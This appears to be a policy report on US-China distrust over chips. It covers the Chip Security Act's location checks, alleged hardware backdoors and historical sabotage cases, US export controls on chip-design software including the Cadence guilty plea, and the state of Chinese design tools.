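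Supporters overstate the clause on kill switches. It only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip working outside permitted places. It does not ban them, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches. The Secretary might still choose such a mechanism, or require one under another law, since the text also preserves the government's other enforcement powers. Nvidia could also build one voluntarily.

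The Action Fund says that signal-based location checks would place a chip to within about 50 miles. It says the checks need only a software update and that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that the update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year.

CSIS also reports that critics say users could fool the system with proxies or artificial delays. This is only partly right, because delay makes a chip look farther from the server than it is, so a chip in Shenzhen couldn't use delay to appear to be in Singapore. Its owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in a device in Singapore. A better objection is that many data centres have no outside connection and leave some chips switched off, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. The June 2026 text deals with this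 by allowing audits and declarations instead.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But at the end of November, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that its specialist cloud customers abroad would have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can keep track of processors so that the US government can audit them.

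The bill has wide support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed, agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The bill was therefore close to becoming law.

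The first tracking requirements would follow within a year or so, but in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates from the committee's text that the further functions might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

The May 2025 text, which was before Congress when the CAC summoned Nvidia, makes China's suspicion easier to understand. It directed the government to study ways of changing how a chip works after export, for almost any foreign-policy purpose. Some Americans read it the same way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets it as covering a kill switch or a deliberate loss of performance. The clause on kill switches appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement dated 15 July 2025,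 but the committee didn't adopt a replacement until March 2026.

None of this is evidence of what the H20 contains. Nvidia had been selling the chip since 2024, and the bill dates from 2025. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) likewise places the summons in the context of the bill and the White House's AI Action Plan, which was published a week earlier and recommended exploring location checks. The bill and the plan describe what American politicians wanted chips to do in future.

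When congressional leaders moved to put the Act into the defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy's spokesman objected to the disruption of global supply chains and the hindering of Chinese companies. The statement quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) does not mention backdoors.

### What Chinese officials have said about design tools

Official Chinese statements about foreign EDA tools are few, and those that are easy to find concern supply. In June 2025 the Ministry of Commerce listed the halt in EDA sales among several American measures it called discriminatory. The State Council's chip policy of August 2020 and the five-year plan of 2021 both call for China to do more of its own research on design tools. When China's market regulator approved Synopsys' purchase of Ansys in July 2025, its conditions protected Chinese customers'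 contracts and the compatibility of the two companies' products with those of rivals. The regulator probably would not have made continued access to Synopsys' software a priority if it had urgently feared sabotage through it.

No Chinese ministry appears to have publicly accused Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA of planting hidden circuits. The closest thing to an official warning about design tools came in July 2025, when the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned in a social-media post that the makers of some foreign chips, devices or software might build in backdoors during design and manufacturing. Its examples were cameras and microphones that a manufacturer could switch on remotely, and it named no design tool.

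Basu and colleagues, most of whom worked at American universities, make the clearest academic argument that a state might order its toolmakers to plant backdoors. Chinese researchers also study hardware trojans, but writing a paper on how to detect them is not the same as accusing a vendor.

Chinese officials may be silent about American design software partly because an accusation would hurt Chinese chipmakers. When officials cast doubt on the H20, they help the Chinese chips that compete with it. Engineers designed many of those chips with American software, so a charge against Synopsys would cast doubt on them too. Officials may worry about the tools in private, but in public they have treated losing them as the main danger.

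### Why the United States distrusts Chinese chips

The US Defense Department's concern is much older than the AI rivalry. In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, warned that chip production was moving abroad and that electrical testing and reverse engineering could not reliably find deliberate changes in a finished chip. The department had already begun paying for access to a vetted factory, at first IBM's, under its Trusted Foundry programme. In 2007 its research agency, DARPA, started the TRUST programme to develop ways of finding trojans.

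Investigators mostly found fraud in American weapons. In 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, covering more than a million parts. Over 70% of the parts whose origin it traced came from China. Many were old chips that had been cleaned and relabelled as new. These chips weren't trojans, but they prove that untrustworthy parts can get into American weapons.

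Congress later moved from restricting individual parts to restricting whole companies. Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, or by the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect in December 2027, five years after the act became law. The government can add other companies with ties to the Chinese state. Agencies may keep equipment they already own.

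The ban depends on who designed, made or supplied the chip, not on what software the designers used. An American chip designed with Empyrean's tools and manufactured by TSMC therefore falls outside it. Contractors may rely on their suppliers' written assurances, so nobody has to inspect the chips. That is sensible if inspection can't find a well-designed trojan, but it means that enforcing the ban will produce no evidence about whether Chinese chips contain trojans. Congress didn't have to show that they do, and security is not the only motive, since the law also reduces American dependence on subsidised Chinese suppliers.

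Among America's allies, Britain has published the most detailed inspections of Chinese equipment. From 2010 the telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in England where staff with security clearances examined its products, including their source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. Staff had also struggled to confirm that the code they inspected was the code running in British networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Years of inspections found no proven state backdoor, but they mostly covered software, which is far easier to inspect than silicon.

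AI agreements raise a more specific fear. If China and the United States agreed to limit AI training, Chinese data centres might use Chinese chips that count their operations and report the total. The chips' designers could add a second circuit that stops the count whenever a program runs a secret sequence of instructions. The chips would still pass attestation, but the reported total would be too low.

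This would be easier than attacking a foreign customer through a design tool. The chip's designer, its owner and the government would be on the same side, so the owner could supply the trigger. The designer could write the circuit directly into the RTL, and an equivalence checker would pass it because the netlist would match the RTL. They would not need a malicious tool, though a Chinese tool might make the deception easier to keep secret. No agreement of this kind exists yet, so the fear is about what a chip could do in future, not an accusation against any chip now on sale.

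### Crypto AG, ProASIC3 and Supermicro

Both sides cite earlier cases of sabotage or hidden access to support their suspicions. The strength of the evidence varies greatly from case to case, and nobody has shown that EDA software played a part in any of them.

| Case | Status | Where the weakness lay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto AG cipher machines | Proven | In the ciphers, which intelligence agencies rigged |
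| Cisco routers on their way to customers | Proven from leaked NSA documents | In implants that NSA staff added in transit |
| Actel's ProASIC3 chip | Hidden access proven, purpose disputed | In test circuitry that belonged to the original design |
| Intel's Management Engine | Vulnerabilities proven, deliberate backdoor only alleged | In a documented separate processor and its firmware |
| Supermicro server boards | Disputed, with no physical evidence published | In an extra chip on the circuit board, according to Bloomberg |
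| Nvidia's H20 | Only alleged | The CAC has not identified one |

Crypto AG is the strongest precedent, and it supports China's view of American intentions. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. The agencies had the company build ciphers that looked sound but that American and German codebreakers could break. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the purchase in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership and the weakened machines later that year.

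The sabotage was in the specification, before anyone designed a circuit. The machines worked as specified, so an equivalence checker would have found nothing wrong. To detect the sabotage, a customer would have needed to find the flaw in the mathematics. China avoided the problem by never buying the machines.

The Crypto AG case also weakens Polian and colleagues' argument that exposure would destroy a vendor. Newspapers reported suspicions about the company in the 1990s, but governments kept buying from it for more than two decades. The case may also make German ownership of Siemens EDA less reassuring to Beijing than one would expect. According to the *Washington Post*, Siemens gave Crypto AG business and technical advice in return for 5% of its sales. This was long before Siemens owned any American chip-design software and is not evidence against that software, but it gives a cautious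 Chinese official a reason to be wary of Siemens.

The ProASIC3 is a chip whose owner loads a circuit design into it after manufacture. Actel, a Californian company, designed it, and its customers included makers of military equipment. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that the chip's test port had undocumented commands, which a secret key unlocked. They recovered the key by measuring small electrical signals the chip gave off while it worked. They reported that an attacker with the key could read or change a design the owner had locked.

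Some early press coverage blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence that China was responsible. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the commands belonged to an internal test facility for checking new chips and analysing failures. It said the facility was disabled in all the chips it shipped and that nobody could access it without the customer's passcode. The researchers maintained that their key got around the owner's protection.

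The simplest explanation is that Actel left a debugging function in place, since chipmakers need such access and nobody has shown that a spy agency asked for this one. Even if that is the explanation, the function was still a backdoor for the chip's owner. There is no evidence that a design tool added the circuitry without Actel's knowledge.

The Supermicro case is the weakest of the three. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had factories in China add tiny spy chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and others. The story relied on 17 anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg repeated and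 widened its claims in 2021, with some named sources, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

Such an attack is possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip onto a Cisco firewall and took control of it, using tools that cost less than $200. Papers leaked by Edward Snowden describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting routers, implanting surveillance devices and sending the parcels on. Both methods alter a finished product, so they require no access to the chip's design.

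### Neither side can prove an absence

Nvidia can't prove that the H20 has no hidden function, and SMIC can't prove the same of the chips it makes. Each could open its design files to the other government, but inspectors might miss a rare trigger or receive chips that don't match the files. Mavroudis and colleagues call the methods for detecting and preventing trojans brittle because new trojans quickly get around them. They also assume that nobody can tell a malicious or defective chip from a sound one, so a chip that passes every test may still hide a trojan.

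One proposed device tolerates the uncertainty about hidden circuits by splitting a secret key among chips from different suppliers, so that the key stays safe as long as one chip is uncompromised. If each supplier's chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that three out of three are compromised is 0.1%. The prototype uses 120 chips and handles keys, signatures and decryption. It doesn't offer a way to train a large AI model on untrusted chips, and the 0.1% figure doesn't hold if the suppliers share an owner or answer to one government.

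Without proof, each government judges the other by what it prepares to do, and defensive measures often resemble preparations for attack. American lawmakers want location checks to catch smugglers, but the checks look to Chinese officials like the first part of a system for controlling chips after export. In 2020 DARPA hired Synopsys and several partners to develop software that automatically builds security functions into chips. The software was meant to protect American chips, but a tool that can add a protective circuit with little help from the designer is also closer to one that can add a harmful circuit.

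China's precautions worry Washington in turn. When Chinese companies replace American chips and design tools with their own, they reduce their exposure to American sabotage, but they also move more of the design process to companies that answer to Beijing, with no American vendor involved. CSIS expects Beijing to cite even limited tracking requirements as proof that China needs its own technology, which would speed up the switch.

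Britain's treatment of Huawei shows how one side's precaution can make the other's products harder to trust. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips designed or made with American technology, including design software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain around unfamiliar parts, and that the Centre could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government, with no new evidence of a backdoor, told its telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

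## What did the 2025 US restriction do, and what is restricted now?

Until 2025 the United States mostly cut off individual Chinese companies, such as ZTE and Huawei, from American design software. In May of that year it restricted sales to the whole country, then lifted the restriction within six weeks as part of a trade deal. Older rules remain in place. They bar Huawei from American design tools unless the US government grants a licence. They also require a licence for any American tool that the vendor knows will help design an advanced chip for production in China.

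### Letters to three companies

On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote to Cadence. The company now needed a licence to supply design software and technology if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) quotes what Cadence told investors about the letter. Siemens confirmed that the government had notified the industry the same day, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

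Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, a day after giving investors its forecast for the year. It withdrew the forecast, and its shares lost more than 10% in two days, as Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reports. Cadence left its forecast unchanged.

BIS usually changes export rules by publishing the new text. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for certain goods. The letter binds that company as a published rule would, but a competitor that receives no letter can keep selling. BIS did not publish the 2025 letters, and much of what is known about them comes from the companies' reports to investors. Such a letter can stop a sale, but it does not order a vendor to change its software.

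BIS had traditionally used these letters for particular customers. In November 2021 it wrote to Cadence about Central South CAD Center, which it suspected of acting as a front for a military university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*. The May 2025 letters treated every buyer in China as a similar risk. BIS had already used letters in August 2022 and April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling particular AI chips anywhere in China. *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, a client note from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the May letters as a new use of the tool. But the Nvidia chips were among the most powerful the company could offer in China, whereas the May 2025 letters covered the ordinary products of a whole industry.

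The letter to Cadence named two codes from the US list of controlled goods, 3D991 for software and 3E991 for technology. Both cover lightly controlled products, which most Chinese customers had been able to buy without a licence. Cadence's sales to the military university, for example, included design programs under 3D991 and ready-made circuit blocks under 3E991. The letter therefore restricted tools and circuit blocks for washing-machine chips as well as for AI processors.

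### What stopped and what kept running

Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter described in Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). Software already installed on customers' own computers kept running. Kirkland & Ellis explains that the vendors could not supply updates, patches or other services for it.

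The restriction also affected renewals. Since December 2024, BIS has explicitly applied the same controls to a licence key, the code that allows a program to run, as to the program itself. If a customer's rental ended in June 2025, the vendor would therefore have needed an export licence to send a new key. If rentals last one to three years and expire evenly over time, about 4% to 11% of them would have run out in the 40 days between the first letters and the reversal.

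Most design teams could probably have worked through a gap of that length. Foundries update their process files about once a month, so a team would have missed one or two matching updates to its tools. The gap would have mattered most to a team that needed the vendor's engineers to fix a fault just before it sent a layout to the foundry. A longer ban would have done far more damage, because every one-year licence would have expired within a year.

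### The connection with rare earths

BIS justified the letters by citing an "unacceptable risk" that the software would go to a military use or user in China. It gave the same reason on the same day in a letter to Enterprise Products Partners, an American pipeline company, about exports of ethane and butane. Chinese factories mostly turn ethane into plastics. The software and these gases are unlikely to have become military risks at the same time.

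The more likely explanation is a dispute over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025. The two countries agreed a trade truce in mid-May, but American officials soon complained that China was approving exports too slowly. Kirkland & Ellis saw the letters as one of several ways the US was putting pressure on China, and suggested that the US government might withdraw them if relations improved.

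After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would lift measures it had imposed while rare earths were not arriving. BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July, effective immediately. Synopsys (2025) announced that it was working to restore access, and Cadence told investors the same, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. The restriction on Synopsys had lasted 34 days.

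When China widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would again restrict software exports, this time covering "any and all critical software", from 1 November. He dropped the plan after meeting Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. In a June 2026 briefing on export rules, the ESD Alliance (2026), the trade group for design-software companies, told its members to watch for a possible extension of the Busan agreement.

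A cut-off and a second threat within five months give Chinese officials good reason to treat losing the tools as the main danger.

### What it cost the vendors

Synopsys' revenue for the quarter to July 2025 was $1.74 billion, below the forecast of $1.77 billion, and its share price dropped sharply. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025) attributes the drop to the restriction, but the company gave a broader explanation. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Cut 10% Staff by FY26* (2025) reports that Synopsys' chief executive named two main causes, weak sales of circuit blocks and trouble at a large foundry customer.

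These explanations overlap. The 3E991 code in Cadence's letter covers some circuit blocks, so a similar restriction on Synopsys could have contributed to the weak sales. Synopsys (2025) reported that its design-tool business was strong in the same quarter. That business could stay strong despite a restriction because customers rent the tools for long periods, and Synopsys can keep recording revenue from existing contracts.

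The annual figures also suggest that the restriction caused only part of the fall in Synopsys' revenue from China, which was about $175 million in the year to October 2025. At the previous year's rate, 34 days of Chinese sales would have been worth about $92 million, so permanently losing all of those sales would explain only about half of the fall. The restriction could have cost Synopsys more if customers cancelled projects or switched suppliers because they no longer trusted the supply.

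Some customers did switch suppliers. Synopsys' management told investors that it was losing market share to local alternatives where export restrictions applied, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration*. In its annual report, Synopsys warned that trade restrictions might encourage customers to develop their own products or turn to foreign or open-source ones. Companies routinely include such warnings, so the remark about lost market share is better evidence of switching.

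But other Chinese customers came back or never left, and both vendors' sales in China recovered. The recovery doesn't prove renewed trust, because a company that expects another ban has good reason to rent foreign tools for as long as it can while it tries out Chinese ones.

### The rules that never went away

When BIS withdrew the letters, it restored the rules that applied in early May 2025. Under these rules, a Chinese company's access to American tools depends on who the company is, what it is designing and where it plans to have the chip made. The rules apply to American software wherever it is, so they cover the tools that Siemens EDA develops in the United States, even though its owner is German. The table draws mainly on the ESD Alliance briefing, which lawyers at Covington prepared.

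| Rule | What needs a licence | Who feels it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Any American tool, however simple, for a listed organisation | Huawei, listed in 2019, and many others |
| Military end users | Certain tools for Chinese military users, even if they are not on the Entity List | Military institutes and their suppliers |
| Gate-all-around transistors (code 3D006, 2022) | Tools specially designed for chips with this type of transistor | Designers who want the newest foreign processes |
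| Packaging and multipatterning (codes 3D992 and 3D993, December 2024) | Tools for joining several chips in one package, or for printing one layer in several exposures | Designers of AI processors, and Chinese foundries |
| Licence keys (December 2024) | A key for any software that itself needs a licence | Customers renewing a restricted tool |
| Advanced chips made in China (section 744.23) | Any American design tool, if the vendor knows it will help design such a chip | Most Chinese AI chip companies that use a Chinese foundry |

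The control on gate-all-around transistors currently matters less than the last rule. A transistor is a switch in which a part called the gate controls the current. In the older FinFET design, the gate touches the current's path on three sides. In a gate-all-around design, it surrounds the path, which reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors. Samsung uses this design for its 3-nanometre process and TSMC for its 2-nanometre one, though process names no longer correspond to any particular measurement. No Chinese foundry is publicly known to make such chips in volume, so a company designing for SMIC doesn't yet need the restricted tools.

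The control is also narrow. The vendors pointed out in 2022 that one program may design both kinds of transistor, so it was unclear which software counted as specially designed for the new kind. Richardson and Aarne report that vendors adapted their products to comply and kept selling them to Chinese engineers. The customers kept an advanced design tool but lost access to one type of transistor.

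The December 2024 controls cover software that is closer to what China's AI companies need. An AI processor usually shares a package with several memory chips, and designing that package takes specialised software. Multipatterning, which splits a dense layer of a chip into several exposures, matters because the Netherlands, under American pressure, does not allow sales to China of the machines that print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore has to use multipatterning, and it needs software to assign the shapes in a layer to different exposures.

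The broadest restriction, Section 744.23, covers any design tool under American jurisdiction, even one that would otherwise need no licence, if the vendor knows that the customer will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China. For processors, advanced-node means roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and newer. An AI chip made on an older process would use far more power for the same work, so the rule covers tools used to design nearly any competitive AI chip that a Chinese foundry could make.

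A Chinese start-up that is not on the Entity List can generally rent American design tools without a licence if it is designing a motor controller for SMIC's 28-nanometre process. If it is designing an AI processor for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, the vendor needs a licence to supply the same program. If it wants TSMC to make that processor in Taiwan, section 744.23 doesn't require a licence for an ordinary design tool, but TSMC faces restrictions on making the chip. Renting the tools to Huawei requires a licence in all three cases.

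The rule depends on what the vendor knows. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a company can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs. But vendors usually don't see their customers' designs, and a start-up can say that it is working on a 28-nanometre chip. The vendor may learn that the chip is more advanced when the start-up asks for help with files from SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Under another clause, a vendor needs a licence for most electronics software if it knows the software will help develop chips for a factory in China but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced chips.

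Cloud services leave a bigger gap in the rules. According to the ESD Alliance briefing, providing software as a service is not inherently an export, although downloading the software or creating controlled technical data with it may be. An engineer in Shanghai who runs a design tool on a server in another country may therefore fall outside rules that would cover an installed copy. The restrictions on listed companies and military users still give vendors reason to check who uses the service.

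### The November 2026 rule on AI chips

BIS changed the rules again on 19 November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies using American AI chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally repeals most of the worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

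Another part of the rule affects Chinese chip designers who use foreign foundries. Since early 2025, a foundry such as TSMC has had to presume that an advanced processor from a designer without US approval is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The foundry or packaging company could overcome the presumption in several ways, such as showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule leaves fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

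Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes a change to the controls on design software, so the controls described in June 2026 probably still apply to the tools themselves.

Even so, the rule makes the choice of foundry harder for a Chinese AI company. A foreign foundry must now treat more of the company's designs as restricted AI chips. If the company uses a Chinese foundry instead, section 744.23 applies and the design tools require a licence. The company can avoid that requirement by using Chinese design software, if that software is good enough.

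### How Cadence's staff supplied a military university

The best-documented breach of these rules involved sales staff at Cadence, a vendor of chip-design software. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) answers to the country's top military body. The United States put it on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export-control officer emailed colleagues to warn that sales to the university now needed a licence.

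Cadence employees in China kept selling without an export license. They sold to a customer recorded as Central South CAD Center, at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university's campus included 54 Deya Road. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues by email to use the university's name only in Chinese characters and the customer's other name in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* includes the email.

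The criminal charge lists 56 exports, worth $45.3 million in all:

- 10 sales and 22 loans of hardware, some of which Cadence's staff installed on the campus
- 17 sales of design software
- 7 sales of circuit blocks

University staff downloaded the software and circuit blocks from Cadence's website. After Cadence ended its relationship with the customer in September 2020, it agreed to let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university. Cadence kept supplying Phytium until February 2021. It put Phytium on hold on 31 March, about a week before the United States added Phytium to the Entity List.

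In July 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew its letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. Its criminal and civil penalties came to more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports, after the two agencies credited part of each other's fines. The agreement needed a judge's approval and was expected to put the company on probation for three years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). Synopsys, another vendor, has told investors that BIS subpoenaed it about transactions with certain Chinese organisations, though a subpoena demands documents and does not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

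The case shows how slow enforcement can be. The illegal sales went on for five years, and BIS added the customer's false name to the Entity List only in June 2022, more than seven years after it had listed the university. That name, Central South CAD Center, had already been in Cadence's records since at least 2002, so nobody had to invent a new company to get around the ban. Sales commissions gave staff a reason not to ask questions. Prosecutors eventually got their evidence from Cadence's emails and contracts.

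A government might order a vendor to supply a doctored tool to a customer like a military university building supercomputers for nuclear research. Nothing in the court documents suggests that anyone did. American officials treated Cadence's sales as a crime, and the company's compliance staff didn't know where some of the products were going.

### Shell companies, old contracts and pirated copies

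Richardson and Aarne consider shell companies and other intermediaries the most likely way for Chinese companies to get restricted tools. Somebody can register a company within days, but officials, who have a small budget and databases that often crash, may take years to shut it down. Richardson and Aarne also describe joint ventures through which a foreign partner could share its licences, and speculate that Synopsys set up a Chinese one in 2019 to supply listed companies. Huawei tried and failed to arrange a joint project with the French-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

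The evidence on old contracts is weaker still. Richardson and Aarne report a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year deal for American tools just before the October 2022 controls. But Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019, so a vendor would already have needed a licence to supply it. A contract from before 2019 would be more useful, because software already installed could keep running until its keys expired. The explicit rule on keys makes it harder for a vendor to argue that it may keep sending new keys under an old contract.

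Piracy needs no cooperation from the vendor, but Richardson and Aarne argue that foundries' frequent process updates limit it. They estimate that individuals without a company behind them can pirate tools only for 28-nanometre and older processes. Huawei could probably pirate tools for newer processes, but they think it would hesitate because foreign courts could punish it for using stolen software in products it sells abroad.

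The argument about updates works for TSMC, which has good reason to protect its relationship with American vendors. It is much less convincing for SMIC, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2020 and has little reason to report a Chinese customer to Synopsys. SMIC could also keep preparing process files for an older version of a tool if an important customer had a working copy, though both companies would lose time and have to fix faults without the vendor's help. Process updates therefore hinder piracy least when a Chinese company designs a chip for a Chinese foundry, which is the case section 744.23 is meant to cover.

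Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much restricted software reaches China by these routes. The $45.3 million in the Cadence case averages about $9 million a year, which is small compared with the vendors' legal sales there, but it covers only one customer that investigators happened to find. Richardson and Aarne assume, without proving it, that Huawei designed its 7-nanometre chip of 2023 with restricted American tools. Huawei may have relied partly on older copies or on Chinese software.

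They also doubt that restrictions on design software have done much harm by themselves. Every such restriction they examined came with limits on chips, manufacturing equipment or access to foreign foundries, and they think analysts blamed the software controls for damage that the hardware controls had caused. The May 2025 letters were the closest yet to a test of software controls alone, but BIS withdrew them before most customers' licences expired.

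## How far can Chinese vendors replace the foreign tools?

A Chinese company that designed its chips entirely with Chinese software would not have to worry about losing American tool licences or about American toolmakers hiding circuits in its designs. Chinese vendors now sell products for nearly every step of the design process, but several of these products have few known users, and Empyrean, the largest vendor, was still making acquisitions to enter core parts of digital design in autumn 2026. Chinese tools are strongest for analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or a battery's voltage. AI processors are almost entirely digital, and nobody has publicly shown that Chinese tools alone can take a competitive one from RTL to a finished layout.

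### What exists for each step

The table mostly reflects vendors' claims about their own products. The third column gives the most advanced manufacturing generation that a vendor says its tool supports, which doesn't mean that anyone has made a chip that way.

| Step | Chinese suppliers | Generation claimed | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level synthesis | No prominent product | None | None known |
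| Simulation | X-Epic, UniVista, Empyrean | Hardly matters for this step | Chinese design companies, mostly unnamed |
| Emulation and prototyping | S2C, Hyper-Silicon, UniVista, X-Epic | Hardly matters | S2C sells in China and abroad |
| Formal verification and equivalence checking | X-Epic and smaller firms | Hardly matters | Little public evidence |
| Logic synthesis | Giga-DA | Unclear | Little public evidence |
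| Late changes to the netlist | Easy-Logic | 5 nm | Nearly 100 companies, mostly unnamed |
| Test insertion | UniVista, Semitronix | Unclear | Little public evidence |
| Placement and routing | X-Times, Giga-DA | Unclear | Chinese design companies, unnamed |
| Timing analysis | Empyrean, Giga-DA | 5 nm (Empyrean) | Little public evidence |
| Final checks on the layout | Empyrean | Unclear | Little public evidence |
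| Analogue design, all steps | Empyrean | 28 nm for most tools, 5 nm for the simulator | Many Chinese analogue designers |
| Display panels, all steps | Empyrean | Does not apply | Panel makers such as BOE |
| Transistor models for foundries | Primarius | Unclear | Samsung, TSMC and Micron |

The early steps of chip design are easier for a newcomer because simulators work on RTL and equivalence checkers on logic, so the choice of factory hardly matters. Two start-ups led by former executives of Synopsys' Chinese business compete here. According to *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022), X-Epic had raised more than $180 million within two years of its founding, and UniVista more than $404 million within about a year, some of it from China's national chip fund. UniVista also tried to buy Pulsic, a British design-software company, but the British government blocked the deal on security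 grounds.

Emulation and prototyping machines run a design on special hardware, thousands of times faster than a simulator could. Kleinhans called the prototyping machines of S2C, a Shanghai company founded in 2003, globally competitive. Of the Chinese products, they probably have the best claim to match their foreign rivals. But S2C has built them around reprogrammable chips from AMD and Intel, so a Chinese customer who replaces an American emulator with an S2C machine still relies on American chips.

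For a company that fears its synthesis tool may add hidden circuits, the equivalence checker matters most. X-Epic announced one in 2023. Little public evidence shows how well it handles a design the size of an AI processor, or who relies on it before sending a chip to the foundry.

Placement and routing is the hardest step to replace. Giga-DA, a Shenzhen company founded in 2018, emerged from the collapse of two American makers of such tools, AtopTech and Avatar. Siemens bought Avatar in 2020, so Giga-DA's layout tool and Siemens' may derive partly from the same earlier software. If so, a customer who compares their results gets a less independent check than they might expect from two different brands.

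Primarius and Semitronix mainly serve factories. Primarius sells software that turns measurements of transistors into the mathematical models that chip designers' tools use. Semitronix designs test structures and analyses production data to find out why some chips on a wafer fail. Each had revenue of about $28 million in 2021, a third of Empyrean's.

SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked maker of chip-manufacturing equipment in Shenzhen, attracted attention in October 2025 when its subsidiary Qiyunfang presented two domestic design programs. The programs are for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out printed circuit boards, which hold finished chips. They do not replace the software used to design the chips.

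### Empyrean's strengths and gaps

Empyrean has complete sets of tools for analogue, memory, radio-frequency and display circuits, according to *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技* (张, 2026). It has more than 700 customers. Its workforce has grown from 687 in 2021 to 1,527, of whom 1,128 work in research and development.

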